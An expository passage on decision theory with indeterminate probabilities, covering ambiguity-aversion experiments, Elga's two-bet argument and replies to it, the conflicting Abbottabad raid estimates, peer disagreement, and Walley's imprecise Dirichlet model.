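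Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, used decks of cards to measure how strong ambiguity aversion is. They varied the proportion of red cards to find where each subject switched between a bet on red and a bet on one of the unknown colours, then did the same with bets on two colours. Someone who treats the unknown colours as equally likely will switch at 1/3 both times. A strongly ambiguity-averse person will still bet on red when its share is somewhat below 1/3, and against red when its share is somewhat above.

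About a third of the observations lay next to the point where both switches happen at 1/3, and no rival theory predicted the data as well as the one that predicts this point. In the best-fitting model, subjects started from a single probability. When they had the opportunity, they strayed from it in the ambiguity-averse direction about 20% of the time and in the other direction about 10% of the time. Part of the difference from earlier work comes from the strict test. If Binmore and colleagues had scored only the one-colour choice, 73% of the observations in one version would have counted as strongly averse, slightly more than the usual 60–70%.

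The 2016 experiments also presented the bets as losses and, in some versions, told subjects the exact range of their chances. Neither change affected ambiguity aversion much. Roughly 30% of choices were strongly ambiguity-averse and 45% were at least weakly so, while 36% to 52% were consistent with a single probability function. Subjects who gave similar answers each time were much more likely to be neutral about ambiguity. But Voorhoeve and colleagues found the same moderate amount of aversion among them as among subjects whose answers varied, so the aversion is hard to dismiss as carelessness.

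In a study with more than 500 participants, Martin Kocher and colleagues found the usual aversion to ambiguity when people bet on moderately likely gains. With losses or low probabilities, people were neutral or preferred the ambiguous option.

These experiments may understate ambiguity aversion because they commonly pay subjects for a random selection of their choices, which lets averse subjects hedge as described above and look neutral to ambiguity. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in their experiment treated their choices as one combined problem. However, Binmore and colleagues removed the simplest way of hedging from one version of their experiment and still found little aversion. Overall, ambiguity aversion is common, but acting as though blue and yellow were equally likely seems to be about as common.

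### Suspicion of the person offering the bet

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, explain Ellsberg's pattern without credal sets. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more about the odds than those who take them, or can change the odds. Suppose the urn's owner wants the agent to lose and can choose the mix after hearing the agent's bet. If the agent bets on blue, the owner will put in no blue marbles. If it bets on red or yellow, the owner will put in no yellow ones. Bet II then never wins and bet III wins only a third of the time, so an agent that simply maximises expected value prefers I to II and IV to III. The proof above doesn't apply to this agent, because its credence in blue depends on which bet it takes.

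On this account, people learn a sensible caution in everyday life and misapply it to urns that nobody is manipulating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy that used lotteries whose prizes were tickets in further lotteries. Of the subjects who combined the odds correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who failed were averse to it. This supports the idea that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, but it doesn't support the idea that suspicion causes it.

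Direct tests of suspicion give mixed results. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, had other subjects fill the urn, so that the experimenter knew no more about it than the person betting. People then favoured the ambiguous bet, reversing the usual preference. In another experiment that Chen reviews, Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets dropped balls through a box of nails hammered in by volunteers who didn't know what it was for, so nobody controlled the mix. Most subjects still avoided the ambiguous bet, although Chen suspects they were responding to instructions stressing how unpredictable the mix would be.

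Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed. Ellsberg's pattern does rather well by that standard, since Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that 80% of subjects still showed it after hearing about the paradox. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people would be embarrassed if they saw where such choices lead over time. For example, someone who chooses this way may let a sunk cost affect a later decision.

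### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against indeterminate probabilities in general, using two bets much like the pair that worried Walley. The bets can be on any uncertain proposition, for example that the untested coin from the previous section will land heads.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |
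| A and B together | win $5 | win $5 |

The agent is offered A and, as soon as it has decided, B. It knows this in advance, cares only about money, values every dollar equally and learns nothing about the coin between the offers. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both however the coin lands, so Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent will take at least one. It need not take both, because an agent that is nearly certain of heads would do better with B alone.

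For an agent with a single credence *p* in heads, at least one of the two bets always has positive expected value. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6, and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4.

With the vacuous range, each bet is worth anything from −$10 to $15. If the agent considers either bet by itself, E-admissibility and maximality let it refuse, and the worst-case rule requires it to. An agent that refuses both gives up a certain $5. The argument also works for narrower ranges. Elga uses one from 10% to 80% and says that a suitable pair of bets exists for any range.

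Levi accepted this result in a similar case, since he denies that an agent must carry a probability over from one choice to the next. Elga offers no further argument against this and only asks the reader to imagine an agent that knows everything about the set-up and still turns down both bets. Most readers will probably side with Elga, because taking both bets guarantees a profit.

A defender of credal sets could adopt a rule that forbids refusing both bets, such as betting as though the probability were the midpoint of the range. For a range of 10% to 80%, the midpoint is 45%, so the agent would take both bets. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support a credence of exactly 45% is also too thin to make a $100 ticket on heads worth exactly $45.

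Sarah Moss pointed out a worse defect, which is that the rule's bets need not match those of any agent with a single probability function. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur and each has a range of 10% to 80%. An agent that prices bets one at a time by their midpoints will pay up to $45 for a ticket on each outcome that returns $100 if the outcome occurs. At that price, the three tickets cost $135 and are certain to return only $100.

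Another possibility is that acting narrows the range. An agent that refuses A might discard every member of its set that favoured A. That leaves a range of 60% to 80%, so the agent will then accept B. But this changes the agent's opinion without any evidence. In Elga's example, someone unsure about rain would become confident of it by putting on a poncho.

The agent could instead keep its opinion unchanged and plan to accept B whenever it refuses A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered B after refusing A, and in another she is offered only B. Accepting B has the same monetary consequences in both, so it is hard to see why she should have to accept it in one but not the other. Elga thinks that, unless she dislikes breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the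 same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

A better reply is to have the agent work backwards from the second offer. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that the worst-case rule then avoids the problem, and Elga agreed in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

Suppose the agent has accepted A. If it refuses B, its lowest expected value is −$10, and if it accepts B, it is sure of $5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected value of −$10 and refusing B leaves it with $0, so it will refuse B. The agent can foresee both choices when it is offered A. Accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts A and then B.

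This works because lowest expected values don't add up the way ordinary expected values do. Each bet has a lowest expected value of −$10, but the pair has a lowest expected value of +$5, since the probabilities that are worst for A are best for B. For an agent with a single credence, B adds the same expected value whether or not the agent already holds A.

Elga's argument about Sally doesn't apply to this reply. Elga compares an agent that has refused A with one that was never offered it, and those two are in the same position. An agent that has accepted A is in a different position, because it already stands to lose $10 on heads and B removes that risk. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele make a related criticism of Elga, that a decision about one bet may reasonably depend on the other when the same event settles both.

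Even an agent that looks ahead may refuse both bets if it uses only E-admissibility, because after refusing A it may still either accept or refuse B. If it also uses Levi's rule about security, it takes both bets, as it would under the worst-case rule. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga demands too much, and that at least one theory with credal sets satisfies a slightly weaker principle, while others do not.

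The agent must also be able to predict its own later choice. Mahtani argues that an agent with a range of credences will have unstable betting behaviour, and uses this against several replies to Elga. This is a serious problem for E-admissibility, which leaves the later choice open. It matters less for an agent that knows it will always follow the worst-case rule. But even this agent needs to know in advance that B will be offered, whereas an agent with a single credence will accept at least one of the bets without warning. Elga also notes that the worst-case rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

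### Defending the refusals

Other philosophers have tried to defend rules that merely permit refusal. Bradley and Steele argue that an agent should make the best decision it can at the time, and that requiring a whole sequence of choices to look good afterwards doesn't help it decide now. This defence is reasonable for an agent that had no idea B was coming, but weak in Elga's case, where the agent can see before it starts that refusing both bets will cost it $5.

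Moss compares an agent with a credal set to someone in a moral dilemma, who can settle on one defensible option and later change her mind. Someone who refuses A because she is inclined to expect heads, and then refuses B because she has come to expect tails, is not obviously irrational at either point. People change their minds in this way without new evidence. However, Elga's agent knows that its opinion about the coin will stay the same, so Moss's defence applies to a slightly different case.

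Susanna Rinard treats the credal set like a vague word. An action is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every member of the set, and definitely impermissible if it is impermissible under every member. If it is permissible under some members but not others, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing both of Elga's bets is impermissible under every member, so the agent definitely shouldn't do that. But there is no fact about whether it may refuse A, or whether it may refuse B. Rinard's theory gives the right verdict about the pair without changing the agent's opinion or inventing a precise probability. It is less useful to an agent offered only A, because it doesn't settle whether the agent may refuse.

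### Accuracy instead of money

A different argument for single numbers is based on how close an agent's credences are to the truth, rather than on bets. The Brier score, a common measure of this, squares the difference between a credence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of 0.8 in rain gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone with that credence expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and would expect 0.17 if she switched to 0.7. A scoring rule is strictly proper if every agent expects a lower penalty from its own credences than from any others.

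As Mahtani reports, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane argue that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for indeterminate probabilities. To illustrate with the untested coin, suppose a rule keeps the Brier score for single credences and gives the vacuous range some penalty *z*. This penalty should be the same for heads and tails because the range treats them alike. A credence of 1/2 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

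If *z* is 0.25 or more, the agent with the range could do at least as well by adopting a credence of 1/2, however the coin lands. If *z* is below 0.25, an agent that knows a coin is fair could guarantee a better score by replacing its credence of 1/2 with the vacuous range. That would be absurd, since the agent would become more accurate by ignoring what it knows. So *z* should be at least 0.25, and the range then has no advantage in accuracy over a single number. Miriam Schoenfield argues more generally that if only accuracy matters and the measure of it meets certain conditions, rationality does not permit indeterminate probabilities.

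Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler accept that no strictly proper rule exists, but reject the demand for strictness. They require only that an agent never expect some other state of opinion to be more accurate than its own. In the coin example, setting *z* at exactly 0.25 satisfies this, because the vacuous range and the credence of 1/2 then score the same.

A tie makes the range permissible but gives no reason to adopt it. The claim that an agent with little evidence *must* have a credal set needs support from something besides accuracy, such as Kaplan's idea of giving evidence its due. The Brier score was unlikely to provide that support because it doesn't depend on the weight of evidence. A credence of 1/2 gets the same penalty whether the agent has a laboratory report on the coin or has never seen it before.

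### Refusing and waiting

Refusing both of Elga's bets looks much more sensible if the agent is only postponing its decision. Suppose the bets stay open while a laboratory measures the coin's chance of heads, at no cost to the agent. Once it knows the chance, it can take A alone if the chance is below 0.4, B alone if it is above 0.6, and both otherwise. Its expected gain will be at least $5, and as much as $15 if the coin has two heads or two tails. Under every probability in the agent's set, waiting is at least as good as anything the agent can do now.

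An agent with a single credence should also wait, by Good's theorem, so this doesn't favour the credal set. If the report costs $1, the vacuous range doesn't determine whether to buy it, just as it didn't determine the value of a test toss. The report is worth anything from nothing to $10, depending on which probability in the range is used.

Ambiguity aversion is also a poor guide to the value of information. Suppose the agent in Ellsberg's experiment can count the marbles before choosing between a bet on red and a bet on blue. If it has a single probability function that makes every number of blue marbles from 0 to 60 equally likely, counting raises its chance of winning from 1/3 to about 0.42. Under the worst-case rule, which best explains the dislike of the unknown mix, the agent would pay nothing to count, because its lowest chance of winning is 1/3 either way. Without counting, it can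 bet on red, and with counting, it may find that there are 30 blue marbles or fewer.

In Elga's original case, both offers expire at once and the agent knows that its evidence won't change, so a refusal is final and worth nothing. The agent can't justify refusing both offers by saying that it doesn't know enough about the coin, because it can collect the $5 without knowing anything about the coin.

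If A is the only bet, the agent doesn't miss a sure gain by refusing it. The agent may take A, or may refuse because it cares more about avoiding a $10 loss than about the chance of winning $15, as Levi's rule about security allows. Such a refusal expresses a preference about losses, and the agent would be wrong to think of it as keeping the question open.

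## The Abbottabad raid: conflicting estimates and the choice to act or wait

In the spring of 2011, President Obama faced a choice that he could postpone, unlike Elga's two bets, which expire as soon as the agent has answered. The CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama could order a raid, leave the compound alone or wait for more intelligence. If he waited, the occupants might notice the surveillance or move away.

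The search reportedly led to the compound through a man thought to be bin Laden's former courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". But the occupant could also have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse. Drawing on an account by the journalist Mark Bowden, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) report the estimates that Obama heard at a meeting in March in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*.

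| Who gave the estimate | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team | 95% |
| Most of the others | about 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| The lowest estimates, from a "Red Team" told to question the evidence | 30% or 40% |

Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and put the odds that bin Laden was in the compound at about 50/50. American forces raided it in May and killed him, but that doesn't make 95% the best estimate on the evidence available in March.

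### From a range to a single number

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have combined their opinions into a point estimate, a single probability. They claim that for a choice among immediate actions, a range of probabilities always implies a point estimate.

Friedman and Zeckhauser compare the analyst's problem to drawing from one of two urns that look the same from outside. The chance of drawing red is 40% from one urn and 80% from the other, so someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of drawing red. They argue that an analyst who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally plausible is in the same position and should say 60%, because any other answer would give one estimate more weight than the other. If the high estimate is twice as credible as the low one, the answer is 67%.

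A simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he leaned towards the low estimates out of caution, or defaulted to 50/50 as people often do when a question is complicated. They would give the Red Team less weight than the others because its instructions biased it downwards. (Some people also suspected the team leader of reading the evidence too favourably.)

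They object to adjusting a probability out of caution because the cautious direction depends on the event. A cautious official would lower the probability of having found bin Laden but raise the probability of a terrorist attack. It is better to count a failed raid as a heavy loss, which raises the break-even probability without changing the estimate.

Averaging also requires the analysts to have the same evidence. Suppose two analysts initially put the probability of war at 5%. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and goes up to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that both would presumably go higher if they shared what they knew. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether war is coming, Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at about 84%, far above either estimate. This was probably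 not a problem for the Abbottabad estimates, because, as Morell said, "We are all looking at the same things."

A harder problem is how to spread the weight within a range. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain that if "remote" means anything from 0 to 10%, it amounts to 5%, which greatly exaggerates many of the risks that analysts call remote. Suppose an analyst thinks a risk lies somewhere between one in a million and one in ten. If equal intervals of probability are equally plausible, the average is 5%. If equal ratios are equally plausible, so that one in a thousand to one in a hundred counts as much as one in a hundred to one in ten, the average is just under 1%. As with the ice falling through a cloud, having no reason to favour any part of the range doesn't settle how to weight it, and without weights the range doesn't imply a single number.

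### What waiting could achieve

Friedman and Zeckhauser restrict their claim to choices made now. They accept that "between 0 and 100%" and "50%" can have different implications for collecting intelligence, just as it is worth tossing the untested coin but not the fair one. They therefore want analysts to also report an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it might move within a stated period as new information comes in.

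They illustrate this with three briefings that Obama might have received, each of which starts from a 70% probability that bin Laden is in the compound. To put a value on waiting, suppose, using invented stakes, that a raid gains 4 if he is there and loses 6 if he isn't, and that not raiding is worth 0. If the probability that he is there is *p*, the raid has an expected value of 10*p* − 6. It therefore breaks even at a probability of 0.6, and an immediate raid at 70% has an expected value of 1.

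| Where the estimate may be in a month | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0 |
| 0% (a 5% chance), 80% (a 75% chance) or 50% (a 20% chance) | 0.5 |
| 0% (a 15% chance), 100% (a 35% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) | 0.9 |

In the first briefing, waiting has no value because no result would take the estimate below 60%. Different stakes would change the values but never reverse their order. The expected future estimate must be 70% in every briefing, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. A single probability function is enough to calculate all these values, as it was for the test tosses.

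Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, later divided an analyst's "confidence" into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information. They use responsiveness to explain the timing of the raid. In autumn 2010, Obama asked officials to find other ways to learn about the compound. Some of these produced useful information, but none identified the occupants, and by spring they had run out of feasible methods. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that had changed, and the change was decisive.

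They contrast this with President Bush's decision in 2007 not to bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were surer about the reactor than they later were about Abbottabad, and they agreed more. But the reactor was years away from producing material for weapons, so continuing to watch it carried little risk. Bush's policy on pre-emptive strikes also required an imminent threat, which gave him another reason to wait. Still, Obama chose to act despite more disagreement among his advisers than Bush had faced.

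Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested how 223 national security professionals at the US National War College think about waiting to act. The participants read about three possible operations, including a hostage rescue, with randomly varied descriptions of the analysts' confidence. They rated on a seven-point scale whether decision makers should gather more information first.

| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change substantially |
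|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement among analysts | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement among analysts | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made no significant difference when more investigation could change the estimate, but it raised the average rating by 0.70 when more investigation probably couldn't. In the second case, people wanted more information because the analysts disagreed, even though the information was unlikely to help. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this way of deciding sensible, but it is hard to justify by the value of information.

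Perhaps the participants hoped the analysts would resolve their differences by talking. That can be worthwhile, since a conversation takes much less time than another month of surveillance. When Obama asked Morell why his estimate was so much lower than the team leader's, Morell said his experience with the intelligence on Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

### Suspending judgement between rival opinions

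Levi's view of indeterminate probability gives a reason to reject the comparison with two urns. There is a fact about which urn someone has picked, but bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound, and there is no further fact about whether the real probability was 40% or 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat Morell's 60% as a description of his belief. In Levi's terms, someone torn between the two estimates has an indeterminate probability, not an imprecise one.

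Friedman and Zeckhauser reply in effect that an agent who finds neither estimate more plausible must weight them equally. This doesn't follow, because the agent may decline to give them any weights. Similarly, someone can have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them.

Levi's positive argument depends on what he calls a confirmational commitment. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) describes this as a rule for what credences an agent should have given each body of information it might accept as certain. An agent can therefore change its credences by changing either its information or its rule, and two analysts with the same information can disagree because they follow different rules. Morell thought that estimates about Abbottabad differed mainly because of people's past experience. In Levi's terms, this could be a difference in rules,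 although what Morell learned from Iraq could also count as information about how often such analyses go wrong.

Suppose Morell's rule gives 0.6 and the team leader's gives 0.95, and Morell wonders whether he should reason more like the team leader. If he uses either rule to decide, he assumes in advance that it is the right one. Levi argues in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* that to avoid begging the question, an agent has to move to a state that rules out neither rival. This state permits more than one probability function, so the agent's probabilities become indeterminate.

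Levi compares this to doubting an ordinary belief. Someone who believes a claim and meets a serious challenge to it should suspend judgement while investigating. He says theorists who require an exact probability at every stage forbid the same kind of suspension, and he describes their policy as "Do not leave any room for doubt."

A Bayesian can answer that a weighted mixture keeps both rules. The agent could give each rule a weight of one half and let the evidence shift the weights. But those weights are an exact judgement about whose reasoning is better, and the parties may dispute them. The dispute would matter little if plenty of evidence were on the way, because different starting weights would usually lead to similar conclusions. By spring 2011 little more evidence was coming, so the starting weights would have largely determined the answer.

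Levi's proposal is also incomplete. Suspending judgement keeps the agent from assuming the result of the inquiry, but it doesn't determine how the agent should choose a new rule afterwards. Levi treats that choice as a separate and serious problem, which the agent has to solve in the context of the particular inquiry.

He also does not think that every disagreement calls for suspending judgement. In *Degrees of Belief* (2005), Levi argues that an agent does not need to justify keeping its present rule until it has good reason to doubt that rule. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (2012), he adds that disagreement alone is not such a reason. When the parties do have good reason to investigate, they should first identify what they agree on and proceed from there.

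### Averages and peers

When Levi's agent suspends judgement between two probability functions, its credal set also includes every weighted average of them. If one opinion gives 0.2 and the other 0.8, the set also contains 0.5 and every other value in between. Levi includes these averages because they have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent that excluded 0.5 from the start would be prejudging how the conflict should end. But as the encyclopedia notes, Levi doesn't make clear why only this kind of average should count as a possible resolution.

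In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler also represent disagreement by a set but don't require it to contain the averages. They consider epistemic peers, people with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. (The advisers in 2011 weren't exactly peers, because the Red Team had been instructed to be sceptical.) If one peer gives rain a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.9, both would be foolish to retreat to 0.5, because they agree that rain is much more likely than heads on a fair coin. Elkin and Wheeler require any resolution to stay within the range of the peers' opinions.

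Averaging satisfies this requirement but can link two events that both peers consider unrelated. In their example, two meteorologists disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow and whether a biased coin will land heads today, but both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather.

| | Heads | Rain | Both | Rain, given heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meteorologist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
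| Second meteorologist | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two functions | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.205 | 0.5125 |

An agent that adopts the average will raise its credence in rain from 0.475 to 0.5125 if the coin lands heads. If it is offered an even bet of 1 on rain, it will bet only after heads, so it will pay up to 0.01 to see the toss. The toss is worthless to both meteorologists, because however the coin landed, the first would decline the bet and the second would accept it. Elkin and Wheeler call it absurd to pay for such information, and recommend keeping the two original opinions as a set, both of which treat the coin as irrelevant.

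Treating the toss as relevant to the weather is not always absurd, though. The second meteorologist thinks heads is more likely than the first does, so heads slightly favours the second's judgement. If being right about the coin is a sign of being right about the weather, the toss is relevant. Elkin and Wheeler allow for this by requiring that agreement about irrelevance be preserved only if nobody changes their mind on learning of the disagreement. Their objection works when skill at judging coins is no evidence of skill at forecasting weather, as seems likely here.

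It also applies to Levi's set, because the average is a member. Levi responds to the general problem by using a weaker notion of irrelevance for indeterminate probabilities. In this example, the range for rain is 0.4 to 0.55 both before and after the toss, so the toss counts as irrelevant in that sense, although someone who used only one member of the set would, for some members, still pay to see it.

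Unlike Levi, Elkin and Wheeler think a peer who keeps her original credence after a disagreement is ignoring evidence. If the second meteorologist stays at 0.55, she will pay up to 55 cents for a ticket that returns one euro if it rains. A peer who has adopted the range 0.4 to 0.55 will pay no more than 40 cents, and so avoids what may be a bad bet. This is a weak argument for the range, because it would favour the vacuous range even more. Someone with the vacuous range never buys or sells tickets, so she never risks a loss.

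Their claim that one shouldn't ignore a peer is more plausible in itself, but it doesn't always lead to a set of probabilities, since they accept that when nine out of ten peers agree, the tenth may reasonably join the majority.

### When every member would pay for a test

Suppose an agent's credal set contains every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for a hypothesis. As in the invented stakes for the raid, acting gains 4 if the hypothesis is true and loses 6 if it is false, so acting has the higher expected value for probabilities above 0.6 and declining has the higher expected value for those below. The agent can buy a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time whether the hypothesis is true or false, and this reliability is the same for every member of the set.

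The value of the test depends on the starting probability. For the member at 0.2, a positive result raises the probability only to 0.5, where acting is worth −1. Declining is therefore better whatever the result, and the test is worth 0. For the member at 0.8, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.5, so the test makes it possible to avoid that loss of 1. A negative result has probability 0.32, so the test is worth 0.32.

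At a price of 0.1, these two members differ on whether to buy the test as well as on whether to act. The test is not worth buying according to members below about 0.3, but it is according to the rest. Gathering data is therefore not a neutral option that the agent can choose whenever its members differ.

The result is different if two tests with independent errors are sold together. For the member at 0.2, two positive results have probability 0.16 and would raise its probability to 0.8, making acting worth 2. The pair is therefore worth 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 for this member.

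| Member's probability | Preferred act without a test | Value of one test | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Decline | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | Decline | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | Indifferent | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | Act | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Under every probability in the range, the pair is worth at least 0.32, so buying it at any total price below that is better than deciding immediately. The agent can buy the pair without first settling which probability of the hypothesis is right.

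There is a complication, because the table lets each member choose for itself after seeing the results. If the tests disagree, every member returns to its original probability, and the agent is as torn as before. This happens 32% of the time. But the agent can choose a plan in advance that deals with it:

- If it would otherwise have declined, it can buy the pair and act only if both results are positive. This is better than declining at once, by at least 0.32 before the price, under every member.
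- If it would otherwise have acted, it can buy the pair and decline only if both results are negative. This is better than acting at once, by at least 0.64 before the price, under every member.

If the pair of tests costs less than 0.32, the agent has a better plan than whatever it would have done without them. E-admissibility and maximality therefore both rule out deciding at once. So does the worst-case rule, because acting only after two positive results has a lowest expected value of 0.32 before subtracting the price of the tests, compared with 0 for declining at once.

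A single test that costs 0.1 gives the agent a reason not to act immediately, because paying for the test and acting only after a positive result is better than acting at once on every probability in the agent's set. But this plan is worse than declining at once if the probability is 0.2. For an agent that would otherwise decline, buying the test is therefore not better on every probability in the set.

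Buying a test is justified when the members agree that it is worth its price, whether or not they disagree about acting. If the test were right only 60% of the time, it would be worthless to the members at 0.2 and 0.8, although they would disagree about acting just as much. If the range were 0.3 to 0.55, every member would favour declining, but one test of the original kind would be worth between 0.12 and 1.22, so they would all buy it at 0.1.

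This condition is sufficient, but an agent that always waited for unanimity would miss some good tests. Suppose the set contains two opinions, 0.2 and 0.9. One test is worthless to both, since the first would decline and the second would act whatever the result, so E-admissibility forbids paying for it. Levi requires the set to include averages of the opinions as well. At one of these, 0.55, the test is worth 1.22, so buying it at 0.1 becomes permissible. Including averages also made a useless coin toss look valuable, but here it lets the agent consider a useful test. Someone who follows Friedman and Zeckhauser and gives the two opinions equal weight will also arrive at 0.55, and will buy the test.

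Unanimity is also a poor rule for the agents who know least. The vacuous range runs from 0, certainty that the hypothesis is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. A test is worth nothing at either extreme, so an agent with that range never has unanimous support for buying one, however accurate and cheap it is. The range needs less extreme limits before every probability in it can favor paying for data.

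The Abbottabad estimates had such limits, from 30% to 95%. With the invented stakes, a conclusive report on who lived in the compound would have been worth 1.2 to someone whose estimate was 30%. It would have been worth 0.3 to someone whose estimate was 95%, because it would have given them a 5% chance of avoiding a loss of 6. If the expected loss from getting the report, including the risks of delay, had been less than 0.3, all the advisers could have supported waiting for it without first agreeing on a probability. By spring 2011 there was no feasible way to get such a report, so their disagreement was no reason to keep waiting.

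## A bag of marbles: drawing until the range settles the choice

By the time Obama had to decide about Abbottabad, the CIA had no way left to learn more. Peter Walley, the statistician behind the maximality rule, studied a problem in which the agent can always gather more evidence. The agent must judge how probable it is that the next marble drawn from a closed bag of coloured marbles will be red. It knows nothing else about the bag at first, not even which colours it contains, but it can draw a marble, note its colour, put it back and shake the bag as often as it likes.

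Walley (1996) answered with the imprecise Dirichlet model, a credal set that gives red a range that is vacuous before the first draw and narrows with every draw. The model turns "keep drawing until you know enough to bet" into a definite rule, and one can calculate how long the rule takes and how often it goes wrong.

### A range that narrows with every draw

A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to the possible mixes of colours in the bag. It needs an expected share for each colour and a number *s*, which controls how firmly the distribution holds to those expected shares when data come in. If *t* is the expected share of red and the agent has drawn *n* reds in *N* draws, Bayes' rule makes the probability of red on the next draw

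(*n* + *s* × *t*) / (*N* + *s*)

Someone would get this answer by starting with *s* imaginary marbles, a fraction *t* of them red, and adding the real ones to the pile. The uniform prior for the untested coin had *s* = 2 and *t* = 1/2, which gives (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

Walley fixes *s* and puts every Dirichlet distribution with that *s* into the credal set, whatever shares it expects. Since *t* can be anything between 0 and 1, the range for red runs

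from *n* / (*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*)

and its width is *s*/(*N* + *s*). Before any draws it runs from 0 to 1. With *s* = 2, 3 reds in 5 draws give a range of 0.43 to 0.71. It takes 38 draws to get the width down to 0.05, and 198 to get it down to 0.01. In Walley's own example, six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With *s* = 2 this gives red a range of 0.125 to 0.375, as Lee confirms in a worked version for the statistical language R.

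In this model, the width of the range measures the weight of evidence, because it depends only on the number of draws. A mix of reds and blues still narrows the range, whereas two witnesses who contradict each other can leave a range as wide as before. After 50 reds and 50 blues, the range for red is 0.49 to 0.51.

The range for red also doesn't depend on how the agent classifies the other colours, which was Walley's main reason for proposing the model. After one red in six draws, an agent with a single uniform prior over the possible mixes gives the next red a probability of 0.25 if it distinguishes only red from other colours, but 0.12 if it uses the eleven basic colour words of English. Walley's range is 0.125 to 0.375 in both cases. Likewise, with *s* = 2, all the onlookers in Elga's toothpaste example would give toothpaste a range of 0.4 to 0.8, however many kinds of object they distinguish.

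### What the choice of *s* decides

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes *s* as the number of draws needed to halve the width of the range. If *s* is close to 0, the agent learns too fast, and after drawing a single red marble it is nearly certain that the next will be red. If *s* grows without limit, the set includes every possible opinion about the bag, and the range never narrows.

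Walley's results suggested a value of *s* between 1 and 2. One reason is that the range should cover the answers from the single priors that statisticians have proposed for cases of ignorance. With two colours, a value of 1 is enough to cover Harold Jeffreys's prior, and 2 is enough to cover the uniform prior. Raising *s* above 2 only weakens the conclusions.

Another argument comes from classical statistics, which judges a method by how often it errs in the long run. Suppose ten draws produce 8 reds, and the question is whether red makes up more than half the bag. A classical test gives a p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if red made up at most half. Bernard shows that this value ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on whether the experimenter had planned to stop after ten draws, after eight reds or after two non-reds, and on how the test counts ties. So the same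 ten draws may or may not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. With *s* = 1, the probability that red makes up at most half the bag has exactly the same range. Walley later generalised this result, and Bernard regards it as a strong reason for making *s* at least 1.

None of this singles out one value. With eleven colours, the uniform prior acts like eleven imaginary marbles, so its answer of 0.12 falls just outside the range for *s* = 2. Bernard considers such priors unreasonable when there are many colours. He prefers *s* = 2 in those cases, but says the question isn't settled.

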